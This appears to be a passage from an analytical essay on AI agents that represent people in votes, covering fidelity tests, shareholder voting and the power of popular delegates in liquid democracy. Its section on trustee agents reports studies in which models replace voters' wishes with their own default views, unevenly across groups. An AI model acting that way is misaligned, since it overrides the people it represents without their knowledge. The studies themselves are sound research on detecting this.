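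In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) let people do much of the work of tailoring their own agents. Twelve people in the UK filled in a survey about their values, personality, household and attitudes to energy. GPT-5 turned each survey into a description addressed to "you". In an interview of about an hour, each participant corrected the description while trying out the agent. One person found the draft somewhat generic, and another objected to being called "in mid-life". By the end, most thought the agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could.

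Participants and agents then separately answered the same questions about five situations, such as when an electric car should charge and whether power interruptions are acceptable. They agreed on some answers but not others. The agents' answers were more alike, more decisive and more abstract than the people's. Fell calls this kind of participation an "overtrust engine" because helping to make an agent raises a person's trust in it while hiding its faults.

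A sample of twelve is too small to show how common this is, but the mechanism is plausible. Few people have settled views on electricity tariffs. Someone who reads a confident, well-phrased answer to a question they have never considered may adopt that answer, and then the agent has shaped the preference it was supposed to represent. A principal's approval of her own agent is therefore weak evidence that it represents her accurately.

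### Testing the agent on questions it has not seen

A better check is to test the agent on answers it hasn't seen. Suppose Ada answers 40 questions about local policy. The agent receives 20 of her answers and predicts the other 20, and she compares its predictions with her answers. She has to write her answers before she sees the predictions, because otherwise they may influence her.

Suppose the agent matches 17 of the 20, or 85%. How far can she trust that figure? Wilson's interval, a standard formula, gives the range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with a test result:

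(p + z²/2n ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

Here p is the share of matches, n is the number of questions, and z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. With p = 0.85 and n = 20, the interval runs from 64% to 95%. At 64%, the agent would cast more than a third of Ada's votes wrongly. If the agent had matched 170 of 200 answers, the interval would narrow to 79–89%.

A short trial is even less informative about rare disagreements. Suppose the agent misjudges Ada only on questions that affect people with asthma, and one question in 50 does. A random set of 20 questions has a 67% chance of including none of these. Ada would need 149 questions for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. It makes more sense to write such questions on purpose, and to read each wrong answer instead of just counting them, because one mistake about the bridge matters more than three about park benches.

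For comparison, designers should also report how well an agent that always sides with the majority does on the same questions. If most members want the same things, that agent will often match Ada without using any information about her. Designers should also ask Ada some of the questions again a month later. If she changes two answers out of 20, it would be unreasonable to expect an agent to do much better than 18.

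### What models have achieved so far

Gudiño-Rosero reports an early experiment in this field, first published with Umberto Grandi and César Hidalgo in 2024. The data came from Brazucracia, a website where visitors chose between two policies at a time during Brazil's 2022 presidential election. The 67 policies came from the programmes of the two main candidates, Luiz Inácio Lula da Silva on the left and Jair Bolsonaro on the right. In total, 267 people made 8,719 choices.

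The researchers fine-tuned six models on half of the participants, using each person's choices and details such as age, sex, education, location and political orientation. The models then predicted the other half's choices from those details alone. LLaMA-2 7B, a small model from Meta, was the most accurate, with 76.7% of its predictions correct. The figure for OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo was 70.4%. All of these models are now several generations old.

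The researchers compared the models with a "bundle rule", which assumes that people on the left always prefer Lula's policies and people on the right always prefer Bolsonaro's. They split the choices by the participant's side and by the candidate whose policy the participant had picked, and the models beat the rule in 21 of 24 comparisons. The models also got between 65% and 77% right when both policies came from the same candidate, where the rule makes no prediction, so their predictions reflected more than party lines.

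It is less clear that the models had learned anything about individuals. The researchers held back some participants for testing, but the models had already seen other Brazilians judge the same 67 proposals, so some of their accuracy may come from knowing which policies were popular overall. Comparing the models with a rule that always picks the more popular policy would settle this, but comparing them with the bundle rule can't. The experiment suggests that a model can guess what a left-leaning 26-year-old man with a master's degree in Rio de Janeiro is likely to want, but an agent acting for one such man also has to know where he differs from the others.

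All six models also predicted liberals better than conservatives or centrists, and people with a college education better than those without. This held even after the researchers trained the models on equal numbers from each side, so adding more conservatives to the data may not fix the problem.

*AI Alignment for Digital Democracy* (Qi, Majumdar and Pournaras, 2026) tested a newer model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and a small open one, Llama 3.1 8B, on 10,912 respondents from three rounds of a large American election survey. The models received each person's race, gender, age, education, ideology and interest in politics, and predicted whether that person had voted for the Democratic or the Republican presidential candidate. Their predictions were correct about 85% of the time. The task was probably easier than the one in the Brazilian experiment, so the eight-point difference in accuracy doesn't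 measure how much models have improved. Ideology is a strong predictor of whether someone chooses a Democrat or a Republican, but a weaker predictor of which of two policies they choose, especially when both come from the same candidate.

Despite that accuracy, the predicted vote share of some groups was wrong by ten points or more. Suppose 50 people in a group of 100 voted Democratic, and the model gets 15 of the 100 people wrong. If about half of the mistakes go each way, the predicted Democratic total stays close to 50. If all 15 go the same way, the total becomes 65 or 35, even though individual accuracy is 85% in both cases.

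Some remedies failed. Asking the model about the same voter several times and taking the majority answer made no difference, since a consistent mistake recurs each time. Telling the model to be fair didn't help, and could double a group's error. Giving the model less information sometimes worked. When Qi and colleagues left out gender, the largest error for any gender group fell by 42% with Claude and 22% with Llama. Leaving out education cut the largest error for any education group by 64% with Claude. Neither change lowered accuracy. But leaving out race increased the average error across racial groups by more than 40%.

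A plausible explanation is that the models exaggerate how differently men and women vote, whereas race correlates with large, real differences in American voting. Designers can't assume that more personal data makes an agent more faithful, or that less makes it fairer. They need to test the agent with and without each item of data. Ada's agent will probably learn more from asking what she thinks about the bridge than from knowing that she is a woman.

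### Judging an agent by the group's decision

So far, fidelity has meant matching Ada's answers. Jarrett, Pîslar and colleagues (2025), in *Language Agents as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, propose a different standard. For them, an agent represents Ada well if the group ends up with an outcome equivalent to the one her own participation would have produced. They measure the failure to do so as

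max L( E[Q(ω)] under π*, E[Q(ω)] under π̃ )

where π* is how the people themselves would behave, π̃ is the behaviour of the group once agents have replaced some or all of them, and ω is the outcome. Q scores how much each participant likes that outcome, E is the average over many runs, and L is the gap between the two averages. The maximum covers every decision procedure and every way of scoring under consideration, so the agent's worst case is the one that counts. A result of zero is perfect.

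This standard is more forgiving than copying because the agent needn't reproduce Ada's spelling or her fondness for anecdotes if they don't affect the decision. But it is stricter in a discussion with several rounds, where small departures from what she would have said can compound and lead the group to a different decision.

Jarrett and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried this on records of 1,662 discussions among 2,290 people in the UK. Participants, in groups of three to five, wrote their opinions on a political question. An AI mediator drafted a statement for the whole group, the participants criticised it, and the mediator revised it. The researchers fine-tuned two models to write the criticisms in the participants' place and tested the models on 462 people whose records they had kept out of the training.

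The revised statements scored clearly worse than the originals when models without fine-tuning wrote the criticisms, and about as well when fine-tuned models did. However, the scores were another model's estimates of how much each participant would agree, not ratings from the participants. The researchers acknowledge that human endorsement would be the firmest basis. The agents also wrote only the criticisms, after people had written their own opinions.

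Judging an agent by outcomes can hide its faults. When the researchers replaced just one person's criticism, a larger model compared the final statements and rated all the agents about equally good, trained or not. The mediator tended to disregard unusual criticisms, so it hardly mattered who wrote any single one. Similarly, an agent that tossed a coin to cast Ada's vote in an election with a million voters would almost never change the result, so it would look like a perfect representative. The definition avoids this problem by taking the worst case over many procedures, including some in which Ada's vote would be decisive, but the experiment used only one procedure. A scheme for AI delegates therefore needs to check each agent against its own principal and also check what happens to the decision when agents replace everyone at once.

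### Satisfaction is not fidelity

In *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents*, Anthis, Burke and colleagues (2026) tested preregistered hypotheses with 746 Americans. Participants helped divide a budget among four AI safety priorities, such as limits on government surveillance or consent for the use of personal data. Everyone went through three processes in random order, each on a different topic, and rated them from 1 to 10.

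| Process | How the participant took part | Average satisfaction |
|---|---|---|
| Direct discussion | Spoke in person with four AI agents that played other people | 7.6 |
| Representation by an agent | Gave an interview to an agent, which then spoke for them | 6.9 |
| A single AI | Gave an interview to one model, which wrote the budget alone | 6.1 |

Participants also rated direct discussion and representation by an agent as fairer than the single AI, with no statistically significant difference between the first two. Anthis and colleagues report that agents closed 68% of the gap in satisfaction between the single AI and direct discussion. That figure matches the results of a longer questionnaire, on which agents closed 0.26 of a gap of 0.38 standard deviations. On the direct comparison in the table, they closed 0.33 of 0.57, or 58%.

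Many participants liked being represented, and some had found it hard to keep up with the AI agents in the direct discussion. Others complained that they had lost their say. One wrote, "it felt like I had no agency in the discussion despite the short interview", and another felt that the agent had been "steamrolled". People whose agents pushed harder for them were more willing to be represented.

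Most participants thought their agent had represented them accurately and had said nothing they wouldn't have said. Yet these judgements explained almost none of the difference in satisfaction between being represented by an agent and taking part themselves. People may have missed taking part itself, in which case a more accurate agent won't make up for it.

The ratings also don't measure how accurate the agents were. Participants rated agents that had just interviewed them, much as Fell's participants did before the separate check. An agent can please its principal by arguing forcefully for a position it has slightly misunderstood, and in the same team's simulations, instructions to argue forcefully also changed how much influence an agent had. Satisfaction matters because people won't use an agent they dislike, but satisfaction ratings can't replace a test on held-back questions.

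People's own views also changed during the study. On average, participants shifted 15.4 percentage points of their budget between the start and end of a direct discussion, and 13.9 points when an agent spoke for them. Some of this may be ordinary inconsistency, since people seldom divide a budget exactly the same way twice. But if a good argument changes Ada's mind, an agent that knows only what she said in the interview will keep defending her old position.

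### Following wishes or pursuing interests

Ada must also tell the agent whether to vote as she would or in what it judges to be her interest. In *From Delegates to Trustees*, Fulay and colleagues found that models drifted towards their own default answers when they estimated voters' long-term interests. The drift was very uneven. On contested policies, the share of votes that matched the model's default changed as follows.

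| Imaginary voters | Following wishes | Pursuing long-term interests |
|---|---|---|
| Republicans | 19% | 62% |
| Independents | 78% | 81% |
| Democrats | 92% | 86% |
| Income under $50,000 | 54% | 76% |
| Income over $100,000 | 73% | 78% |

For the Republicans, at least 43% of votes changed. A Democrat who asked such an agent to look after her interests would see little change in its votes, but a Republican would see many of them change. On questions where experts largely agree, the Republicans' agreement with the experts rose from 68% to 87%, which some people would count as a benefit. The drift also varied by policy. With Claude Sonnet, for example, agreement with the model's default on raising the minimum wage fell from 36% to 28%.

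Larger models drifted further than smaller ones from the same company. The gap on contested policies was 20 points for GPT-4o and about 10 for its smaller version. Fulay and colleagues suggest that larger models may be better at taking on a voter's views but also have stronger leanings of their own. If so, progress in AI alone won't remove the problem.

Wishes are a better default than interests, because Ada can check the agent's votes against her own answers but not against her interests over the next 30 years. She can still have the agent take the long view by stating it as a wish, such as "Put clean air first, unless it adds more than ten minutes to my journey to work." She has then decided for herself how to weigh her asthma against her convenience, and she can see whether the agent follows her instruction.

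The agent can also warn her before the vote when it thinks what she wants would be bad for her, and let her decide.

Some proposals fall between the two and have the agent vote as Ada would if she had time to study the question. This is attractive because her hurried answer may not be what she really wants. To test it, Ada could spend an evening on each of a few questions, reading the traffic study and hearing both sides, and then compare her considered vote with the agent's earlier prediction. Without such a test, the model's own views can easily replace Ada's in the prediction.

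### How much to tell the agent

The better an agent knows Ada, the better it can represent her, but telling it things takes time and costs her some privacy. Chen, Huang and Luo (2025), in *Generative AI as Digital Representatives in Collective Decision-Making*, analyse this choice as a game between two people. Each person's agent starts from a default guess about what people in general want, and moves towards its principal's true wish as she reveals more:

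agent's position = λ × true wish + (1 − λ) × default

The weight λ rises from 0, when she reveals nothing, to 1, when she reveals everything. The group's decision is the average of the two agents' positions. Each person wants the decision to be close to her own wish but also wants to limit the burden of revealing things.

Suppose the question is how many hours a day to close the bridge, and the model's default guess is six. Ada and Ben both want nine. In Chen and colleagues' illustrative formulas, λ equals a, the share of her information that a person reveals, and the cost is −ln(1 − a). Under these formulas, Ada and Ben each reveal two-thirds of their information, relying on the other to do part of the explaining. Both agents then ask for eight hours, and the group gets eight, although both people wanted nine.

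Suppose that Eva replaces Ben, and that she wants the bridge closed for only three hours. Ada and Eva each reveal eight-ninths, because each fears that the other's agent will pull the decision away from her. Their agents ask for about 8.7 and 3.3 hours. The average is six, the same as if the women had stated their wishes in person. People who disagree tell their agents more, which in this example makes the decision more faithful to their wishes.

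Nobody in the model reveals everything, but this follows directly from its assumption that full disclosure carries an infinite penalty. The model also leaves out lying, though in practice Ada might tell her agent she wants twelve hours in the hope of getting nine. It covers only two people. With thousands, each person's disclosure would barely move the average, so by the same reasoning most of them would probably tell their agents very little.

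Another result is that someone whose wishes lie close to the default can have an adequate agent without revealing anything, while someone with unusual wishes has to disclose a great deal to get one as good. This matters for fairness because the people whom models already represent worst must give up the most time and privacy. A public scheme might offer them longer interviews or stronger data protection.

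Others may misuse what the agent learns about Ada. Fell kept all interview and agent data private, partly because a description good enough to predict a person's answers could also help somebody impersonate them. For most mandates, Ada can reduce this risk by telling the agent only her priorities, and her reasons for them, on the subjects the mandate covers.

### Agents for people who invest through funds

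Shareholder voting may be a good place to try such agents. Someone who invests in a mutual fund owns a small part of many companies, but the fund's manager casts the votes at the companies' annual meetings. Large managers such as BlackRock and Vanguard have begun to let investors choose among a few ready-made voting policies, such as one that stresses environmental and social goals. Few investors do so, and in Vanguard's pilot only 2% of those eligible chose a policy.

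*Shareholder Democracy with AI Representatives* (Fulay, Demir and colleagues, 2025) proposes giving each investor an AI agent. The agent would learn from the investor's answers to background questions, views on particular policies and open-ended explanations of those views, and it would be updated periodically. It could be built by prompting or fine-tuning a model, though an agent fine-tuned only on environmental votes might do badly on executive pay. For each proposal, the agent would estimate the probability that the investor would vote yes. The fund would weight each probability by the investor's share of the fund's money and add up the results.

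The details of that sum can decide the vote. Take a fund with three investors, who own 60%, 30% and 10% of it, and suppose their agents put the probability of a yes at 55%, 20% and 10%. The weighted total is

0.6 × 0.55 + 0.3 × 0.2 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.40

so a fund that follows the majority votes no. But if each agent first rounds its estimate to a plain yes or no, the largest investor counts fully as a yes, the total becomes 60%, and the fund votes yes. Fulay and colleagues leave both options open. Rounding treats a near coin toss as a firm opinion, so a fund should at least ask the large investor before relying on it.

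Investors would receive a notice of each vote with the agent's reasons and could correct the agent for future votes, but the correction would come too late for a vote that had already taken place. Fulay and colleagues also warn that investors might stop paying attention, that agents might represent some groups less accurately than others, and that legal responsibility is still unsettled when an agent misrepresents its principal. It also matters who supplies the agent. Fell's participants distrusted the idea of an energy company providing an agent to manage their energy use, and investors have similar reason to be cautious if a fund manager builds the agents that are supposed to instruct it.

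Still, an agent can meet a lower standard here than in an election. Most of these investors cast no votes today, so even a moderately faithful agent might represent them better than a manager who knows nothing about their views. Fulay and colleagues have not yet run an experiment, but they describe a simple one in which investors vote on existing shareholder proposals and the researchers check how well the agents predict those votes. The trial should recruit a random sample of the fund's customers rather than the 2% who volunteered for Vanguard's pilot, who would be easier to recruit but probably need an agent least.

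## Measuring and limiting the power of popular delegates

Hundreds of other people may also want a delegate who votes as Ada would. If they all choose the same one, that person or agent may be able to decide votes alone, even though each principal delegated only one vote. Whoever runs the scheme has to measure that power before trying to limit it.

### The Pirate Party's super-voters

The fullest record of popular delegates comes from the German Pirate Party, whose members voted in public. Kling and colleagues analysed daily copies of its LiquidFeedback database from August 2010 to November 2013. The database held 13,836 users, 14,964 delegations and 499,009 votes on 6,517 proposals. Each proposal received only about 77 votes on average, so a few dozen delegations could greatly affect the result.

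Most voters had no delegations, and only 38 had more than 100. Voting weights roughly followed a power law with an exponent of 1.38, so for every 100 voters with a given weight, nearly 40 had twice that weight. The median voter had voted eight times, while 54 members had voted more than a thousand times.

Kling and colleagues found that delegations became more unequally distributed over the period. They measured this with the Gini coefficient, which is 0 when everyone receives the same number of delegations and approaches 1 when one person receives them all. Pairs of members who delegated to each other in different subject areas became less common as more votes went to "super-voters", who did not delegate back.

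Party members objected to the power of super-voters. *Der Spiegel* reported that one super-voter's "vote was like a decree" although he held no party office (cited in Gölz, Kahng and colleagues, 2021, *The Fluid Mechanics of Liquid Democracy*). After a party congress in late 2011, members argued about whether the system was democratic at all, and many stopped using it.

### Why weight is not power

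Kling and colleagues give the example of three delegates who hold 5, 4 and 1 votes. Suppose a proposal needs six of the ten votes. The delegate with 5 votes can pass it with either of the others, but those two have only five votes between them, so the delegate with 4 votes has no more power than the delegate with 1.

The Banzhaf index expresses this as a number. It counts how often each delegate is indispensable across all the groups that could pass a proposal, meaning that the group would fall short without them. Three groups can pass the proposal here: the delegates with 5 and 4 votes, the delegates with 5 and 1, and all three together. The delegate with 5 votes is indispensable in all three groups, the delegate with 4 only in the first, and the delegate with 1 only in the second. That makes five cases, so the normalised shares of power are 60%, 20% and 20%, while the shares of the votes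 are 50%, 40% and 10%.

The Banzhaf index treats every combination of yes and no votes as equally likely. Among the Pirates, though, the average member approved 71% of proposals, and members tended to agree on which ones deserved support, so the index understated how often heavily weighted delegates could decide a vote. Kling and colleagues got the best predictions from a formula that gives all voters the same chance of approving a particular proposal and assumes that this chance is usually high. A platform with its own voting records should therefore measure power from those records.

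### Potential and exercised power

Kling and colleagues define two such measures. A delegate has potential power in a vote if the result depends on which way they vote. They exercise that power if the result would have been different without them and the votes they carry. Potential power exists when

0 < qT − Y < w

where T is the number of votes cast, q is the share needed to pass, Y is the number of yes votes from everyone except the delegate, and w is the delegate's weight. The middle term is the number of yes votes still missing.

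Suppose a proposal needs two-thirds of 100 votes, and one delegate casts 10 of them. If 62 of the other 90 votes are in favour, the proposal is still five votes short, so the delegate can decide the result. If the delegate abstained, the proposal would pass with 69% of the 90 votes cast. If the delegate votes yes, it still passes, so the delegate has not used this power. If the delegate votes no, support drops to 62% and the proposal fails, so the delegate has reversed the result.

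In the party's records, potential power rose roughly in proportion to weight, but exercised power rose much more slowly. On average, delegates reversed about a third of the results they could have decided. Kling and colleagues also recounted every vote without the delegations, and 84.9% of results stayed the same. They conclude that super-voters used their power wisely and made the system more stable.

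The recount removes the delegated votes but doesn't add the votes that the principals would have cast themselves. In the first version of the bridge vote, Chloe's side won by 4 to 2. Without delegations, the result is a tie between Chloe and Eva, because the other four members disappear from the count. Had everyone voted in person, Ben would have opposed the closure, and nobody knows what Dan or Femi would have done. The figure of 84.9% therefore compares delegation with a vote in which the delegators stay at home, which is useful but not the same as comparing it with direct democracy. If the remaining 15.1% applies to all 6,517 proposals, delegations changed the outcome of nearly a thousand of them.

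The figure of one-third also needs a benchmark. When a delegate can decide a vote, one of their two choices reverses the result that would have occurred without them and the other confirms it, so a delegate who tossed a coin would reverse half of these results. Where a proposal needs two-thirds to pass, as it typically did in the party, a delegate who tends to vote yes would reverse fewer. Suppose a delegate casts 9 of 100 votes. They can decide the result when 58 to 66 of the other 91 votes are in favour. Without the delegate, the proposal would fail at 58, 59 or 60 and pass at 61 to 66. If all nine numbers are equally likely, a delegate who approves everything reverses one-third of these results without exercising any restraint.

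Kling and colleagues estimate that a super-voter with a weight of 100 voted yes about 76% of the time. A delegate who voted yes at that rate regardless of what others thought would reverse about 41% of the results in this example. The observed figure is 34%, which leaves a fairly small difference to be explained by restraint or agreement with other members.

### Did social control restrain them?

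Kling and colleagues suggest that super-voters felt watched. A super-voter with a hundred votes could defeat a proposal by voting no, everyone could see how they voted, and principals could take their votes back at once. Before they had many delegations, super-voters had approved proposals no more often than other members, but afterward they became more likely to vote yes. Other members became more critical with experience, and the approval rate in votes they cast themselves fell from about 80% to below 50%. Super-voters were unusually active, so one might have expected the same of them.

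This makes social pressure plausible, but the data can't separate it from shared opinion. The formulas that assumed a common opinion on each proposal predicted power much better than those that assumed independent voters, so super-voters may often have sided with the majority because they agreed with it. Every vote in the party was public, so there were no secret votes for comparison.

DAOs offer a partial test. *Analyzing Voting Power in Decentralized Governance* (Fritsch, Müller and Wattenhofer, 2022) applied the same two measures to Compound, a lending service, and Uniswap, an exchange for digital tokens. One Compound delegate could have changed the outcome of five of the nine proposals they voted on. Yet large delegates seldom reversed a result, and as a group they disagreed with small delegates on only 6 of 84 Compound proposals and 1 of 10 Uniswap proposals.

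Popular delegates may have seemed restrained because contested proposals seldom reached a final vote. Uniswap, for example, requires two preliminary polls. Fear of losing followers can hardly explain the restraint, because more than 90% of the delegated votes in both organisations belonged to delegates who got most of their votes from a single token holder, and in many cases delegate and holder may have been the same person. If most proposals are uncontroversial by the final vote, popular delegates can look restrained without any social control.

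It is also questionable whether voting yes under pressure is a wise use of power. Kling and colleagues point out that increasingly critical members would have blocked nearly everything if delegates had not kept the approval rate at around 70%. But one could equally say that the delegates passed proposals that experienced members, voting for themselves, would have rejected.

Kling and colleagues warn that delegates who don't use their power now may use it later. Gölz and colleagues add that super-voters are attractive targets for bribery and may find it easier to make deals among themselves than to persuade the membership. Principals can revoke their delegations when they find out, but the vote may be over by then.

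### Long chains carry less weight than they seem to

The developers of LiquidFeedback think critics overestimate the power of some delegates. Behrens, Kistner and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Temporal Dimension in the Analysis of Liquid Democracy Delegation Graphs* that a map of delegations shows who would act for whom but not who will vote. Chloe, for example, appeared to hold four votes on the bridge until Ben's override left her with two.

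Grossi and Nitsche turned this into a model. Suppose every member has the same chance v of voting in person on any question, and a vote moves one step along the chain whenever its current holder doesn't vote. When a delegate votes, their expected weight is

1 + (1 − v)^d₁ + (1 − v)^d₂ + …

with one term for each follower, where d is the number of steps from that follower to the delegate. In the bridge example, Ben and Dan are one step from Chloe and Ada is two steps away. If v is 50%, Chloe's expected weight is 1 + 0.5 + 0.5 + 0.25 = 2.25, not 4.

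Delegations passed along a long chain add far less power than direct ones. A delegate at the end of a single chain of 10,000 people can expect to cast about 2 votes, whereas one with 10,000 direct delegations can expect to cast 5,001. Grossi, Nitsche and colleagues (2026) prove in *Power in Liquid Democracy* that a chain of any length adds at most one expected vote if people vote in person at least half the time. They also show that expected weight is the only measure of power that meets five conditions they consider reasonable, including that your power depends on who delegates to you and not on whom you delegate to.

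An earlier measure supports the same conclusion. *Power in Liquid Democracy* (Zhang and Grossi, 2020) extended the Banzhaf index to include people who delegate. In one example, three of four members delegate, and a proposal needs three votes to pass. If all three delegate directly to the fourth, that delegate's unnormalised index is 1/2. If their votes reach the delegate through a single chain, it is 1/4. The delegate's weight is 4 in both cases, but the index is lower in the chain because the delegate depends on everyone in between.

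Grossi and Nitsche conclude that transitive delegation restrains power, and that limiting such delegation might backfire. If Ada is not allowed to delegate to an acquaintance who passes her vote on, she might delegate directly to somebody famous, whose voting weight grows with every new follower. This is plausible, but nobody has tested whether people would react that way.

The size of the effect depends on how often people vote. If v is 10%, a very long chain is worth about 10 votes, and if v is 1%, about 100. The Pirates were probably much closer to 1% than to 50%, because the median member who delegated had voted on only 42 of the 3,565 issues over the whole period. At such rates, short chains would have lost hardly any weight. With v at 1%, three people in a chain add 2.94 expected votes instead of 3.

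The model also assumes that members decide independently whether to vote. Suppose instead that everyone in the chain of 10,000 is interested in the same half of the questions and votes only on those. The delegate at the end then casts one vote on those questions and all 10,001 on the rest, so the average is 5,001, as with direct delegations. A delegate at the end of a long chain may therefore have little power in a famous dispute but a great deal over a technical amendment that few people read. Platforms should report expected weight alongside the total, but calculate it from how often people actually vote on each kind of question.

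### Capping a delegate's weight

The obvious remedy is to limit how many votes one delegate may cast. Even a small cut can change the balance of power. If the delegate with 5 votes in the earlier example has to give one to the delegate with 1, the weights become 4, 4 and 2. Any two delegates can then pass a proposal, so each holds a third of the power. Before the change, the largest delegate held 60%.

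The central cap that Kahng and colleagues propose also protects accuracy, under mild assumptions about how competent voters are.

The scheme then needs a rule for votes above the cap. It can refuse them, so that Ada loses her chosen delegate if other voters filled the cap first, or it can give them to someone else. The capped procedure in *Vote Delegation with Unknown Preferences* (2021) gives each delegated vote to a randomly drawn voter who is still below the cap. If every voter reaches the cap, the remaining votes go unused. This spreads power well, but Ada's vote may go to someone who wants the opposite of what she wants, which is worse than letting her abstain when the question is one of values.

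Caps are also easy to evade when votes are public. Gölz and colleagues repeat an argument by LiquidFeedback's developers that people whom a cap stops from delegating to their favourite delegate can copy that delegate's ballot instead. The delegate keeps the same influence, but it no longer appears in any count. In *Readers Asked LiquidFeedback Developers Answer*, a column in their journal, the developers add that copying by hand takes time, while people who can program would have bots do it. A cap would then mostly restrict people without technical skills. AI agents let many people who can't program automate the copying too, so a cap may restrict hardly anyone.

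Where delegates can open extra accounts, as in DAOs, they can avoid a cap without anyone's help.

### Letting people name two acceptable delegates

Gölz and colleagues prefer a voluntary method. If Ada would be equally happy with Ben or Eva, she can name both, and the platform gives her vote to whichever one leads to the delegate with fewer votes.

They analysed this with a model in which people join one at a time, and each newcomer either votes or delegates to earlier arrivals. When newcomers choose at random and name one person, the largest weight grows at least as fast as some power of the number of participants. If that power were one-half, going from 5,000 people to a million would multiply the largest weight by about 14. When every delegator names two people, the largest weight is about

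log₂(ln t) + a constant

where t is the number of participants. Going from 5,000 to a million adds less than one vote to this formula.

The improvement comes from comparing the two options. If the platform picked one of Ada's two names at random, some delegates would still accumulate very large weights. When it picks the lighter one, a delegate who is ahead gains a vote only if both of a newcomer's choices lead to delegates at least as heavy as that delegate.

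People tend to choose delegates who are already popular, so Gölz and colleagues also simulated that tendency in groups of up to 5,000. When a person's chance of being chosen rose in proportion to their popularity, letting people name two possible delegates still considerably reduced the most votes any one delegate held. Naming a third added little, and most of the benefit remained when only some delegators named two. The method failed when popularity had a much stronger effect on choices, because nearly everyone then named the same person twice. The researchers consider that case unrealistic, but they have no data from real voters who were offered two choices.

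The drawback for Ada is some uncertainty about who will represent her. The platform also gains power, since it decides which of her delegates gets the vote. Gölz and colleagues therefore propose that the platform assign all the delegations before anyone votes and let her override the result. They also advise against requiring voters to name two delegates, because someone who trusts only Ben might add a celebrity as the second, knowing that the celebrity is too popular to receive the vote.

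### Hiding who is popular

A platform can also avoid advertising its largest delegates. Tally lets users sort delegates by voting power, which draws the most attention to those who already have the most votes. Listing delegates in random order, or by how often they have agreed with Ada, would take almost no extra work. She should still be able to see a delegate's voting power before she confirms her choice, because she may not want to add to a large block.

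Nobody seems to have measured how much such a change would help. In experiments on other websites, visible popularity attracted more approval, but Li and Pournaras (2026) note in *Resilient Liquid Democracy* that no experiment on liquid democracy has varied whether people can see each other's delegations.

One proposal is to hide delegations completely until voting closes. Each voter submits an encrypted ballot with a ranked list of delegates and, if they like, a fallback vote. A committee holds the pieces of the decryption keys and publishes them at a set time. The system then follows each list to the first delegate who voted. If none did, it counts the fallback vote. Afterwards, anyone can check the whole count.

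Li and Pournaras tested the design in simulations based on real ballots. They used 222 voters from Aarau, a Swiss town whose residents had voted on how to spend part of a public budget, and assumed that the less expert half would delegate. They then removed the 30% of delegates with the most delegations, to simulate delegates forgetting to vote or being attacked. The table compares sealed delegation with open delegation under strong herding, where voters flock to delegates who are already popular.

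| | Sealed | Open, strong herding |
|---|---|---|
| Share of delegations held by the largest delegate | 14% | 64% |
| Votes lost, one delegate each | 30% | 51% |
| Votes lost, ranked backup delegates | 21% | 42% |
| Votes lost, backups and a fallback vote | about 3% | about 3% |

In twenty larger elections from Warsaw, Amsterdam and Budapest, backups and fallback votes together reduced the share of votes lost from 26% to 3%. The remaining 3% was the failed delegates' own ballots, since delegates made up 10% of the electorate and 30% of them failed. Sealing did not contribute to the reduction, because any scheme in which every delegator leaves a fallback vote would get the same result, even without encryption.

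Sealing reduces concentration in the simulation, but the amount depends on how strongly people follow the crowd. Li and Pournaras had no measurement of this for delegation, so they took a plausible range from other online networks. The 64% figure comes from the top of that range.

The drawbacks are considerable. While voting is open, Ada can't see how many votes her delegate already has, and delegates don't know how many people rely on them. All ballots become public afterwards, so an employer could still punish her for her choice. Sealing also suits a single vote better than a standing delegation, because the first count reveals who is popular before the second vote begins. And to cast a fallback vote, Ada must answer the question herself, though she delegated because she had no time to study it.

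Backups can also hide a delegate's failure to act. Behrens and colleagues oppose automatic rescue of unused votes because they think people should notice such failures and choose a better delegate. Notifying Ada whenever a backup takes over would meet most of this objection.

Spreading votes among more delegates doesn't make those delegates resemble the people they represent. In the Aarau simulation, the least expert half was younger and strongly supported a free clothes exchange. When they delegated under sealed conditions, the exchange lost its funding in 98% of runs because their older delegates gave it few points. The overall result was slightly further from the full-participation result than if the delegators had abstained. It came much closer when each delegate submitted the average of their followers' ballots, but human delegates would need to know those ballots, and under sealing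 they don't even know who their followers are.

### When the popular delegate is an AI agent

Suppose a clean-air campaign publishes an AI agent that votes on every transport question, and 5,000 people choose it. Like a human super-voter, the agent applies one set of priorities and casts all their votes the same way. Its followers have probably chosen it directly, so there are no intermediate delegates who might break up the block by casting their own votes.

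Social control is also weaker. Public criticism can't pressure software, though it may pressure the campaign that runs it, and the campaign can update the agent overnight to vote differently. The super-voters' tendency to side with the majority would not be a virtue in an agent. If Ada's agent is supposed to follow her wishes, it should oppose a popular proposal when she would, even if its votes decide the result.

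A cap on each agent would achieve little, because the campaign could publish the same agent under ten names. The cap has to apply to the combined votes of all the agents that a person or organisation runs, which requires knowing who runs each agent. Potential power also has to be measured for all of an operator's agents together. Suppose a proposal needs more than half of 100 votes, and 45 of the 80 votes cast by other people are in favour. An organisation with four agents of 5 votes each can decide the result, although no single agent can.

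Naming two acceptable delegates still makes sense if they are independent of each other. Ada might name the campaign's agent and a neighbour, or agents from two organisations that use different models. If both agents run on the same model, the same errors may affect both, even if the platform balances the votes between them.

Changing the order of the list is worth doing for AI agents too, and it is easy. Sealing the counts is less convincing, because many people may use an agent that came with their phone, regardless of delegation counts, and the company that runs it could learn the count from its own servers. Li and Pournaras argue that their design suits both human and machine delegates, since one failure in a widely used model could affect every vote that relies on it.

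The backup delegates are the most useful part of the proposal here. An outage would stop the agent from casting any of its 5,000 votes, so Ada's backup should be a person or an agent on a different system. But a backup takes over only when the first delegate casts no valid vote, so if a faulty update makes the agent vote the wrong way, the system counts all 5,000 wrong votes.

AI also offers a remedy, because a service can cast a separate vote for each principal, as Hidalgo's digital twins would. A human delegate with 5,000 followers can't easily do this, since they can't ask each follower about the bridge. Where the technology allows separate votes, a public scheme should refuse agents that cast a single vote on behalf of all their principals, although separate agents built on a common model may still vote as a block.

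## Counting agents that share one AI model

Suppose 1,000 voters each have a personal agent, and 400 of those agents run on the same language model. If that model leans towards closing bridges to cars, the lean can affect 400 votes at once. The delegation record would still show equal voting weights, because each agent casts one vote for one person, so a cap on voting weight would never apply.

Agents that share a model may vote alike because the people they represent agree, which is how representation should work. They may also vote alike because the model fills in missing information about each person with the same assumption. The vote count looks the same in both cases, so detecting a bias that comes from the shared model takes other evidence.

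### Similar opinions on Habermolt

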